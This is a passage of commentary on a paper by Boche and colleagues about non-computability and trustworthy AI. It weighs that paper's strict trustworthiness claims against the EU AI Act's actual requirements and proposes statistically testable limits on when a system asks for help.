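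They note that the impossibility depends on how one describes the ground truth, and that some descriptions avoid it. They call their notion of trustworthiness "rather strict" and say that others are easier to put into practice. They add that the framework paper deals only with inverse problems, so its conclusions may not carry over to other tasks. The paper also accepts that people can use AI systems without such guarantees if they acknowledge the drawbacks. Self-driving cars, for instance, might become accepted because they reduce accidents, although the lack of guarantees could raise questions of liability.

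The AI Act requires less than the paper's strict reading of it. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare along with the relevant accuracy metrics. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is narrower than a right to know every factor. None of these articles requires a system to be right on every input or to detect all of its own mistakes. The paper cites the Act through a 2023 European Parliament briefing, published the year before the EU adopted the final text.

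The mathematics also applies to fewer systems than Boche and colleagues suggest. They write that digital implementations of decisions about physical processes don't satisfy the requirements for trustworthiness, but some of these decisions are computable, for example when there is a gap between the classes. If the legal requirement covers only a system's labels for digital images of a fixed size, the domain is finite and each image has only one representation, so the classifier is computable by their own theorem on bounded integer domains. Non-computability remains a problem only if the law requires the correct label for the underlying physical quantity and classifying that quantity is non-computable.

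These results would matter for a rule that required a system to ask for help exactly when its answer would be wrong. A regulator could instead set two limits, for example that a system must ask for help in at least 99.9 per cent of the cases it would get wrong and in at most 5 per cent of the others. Statistical tests can check whether a system meets both limits if the true labels of the test cases are known.
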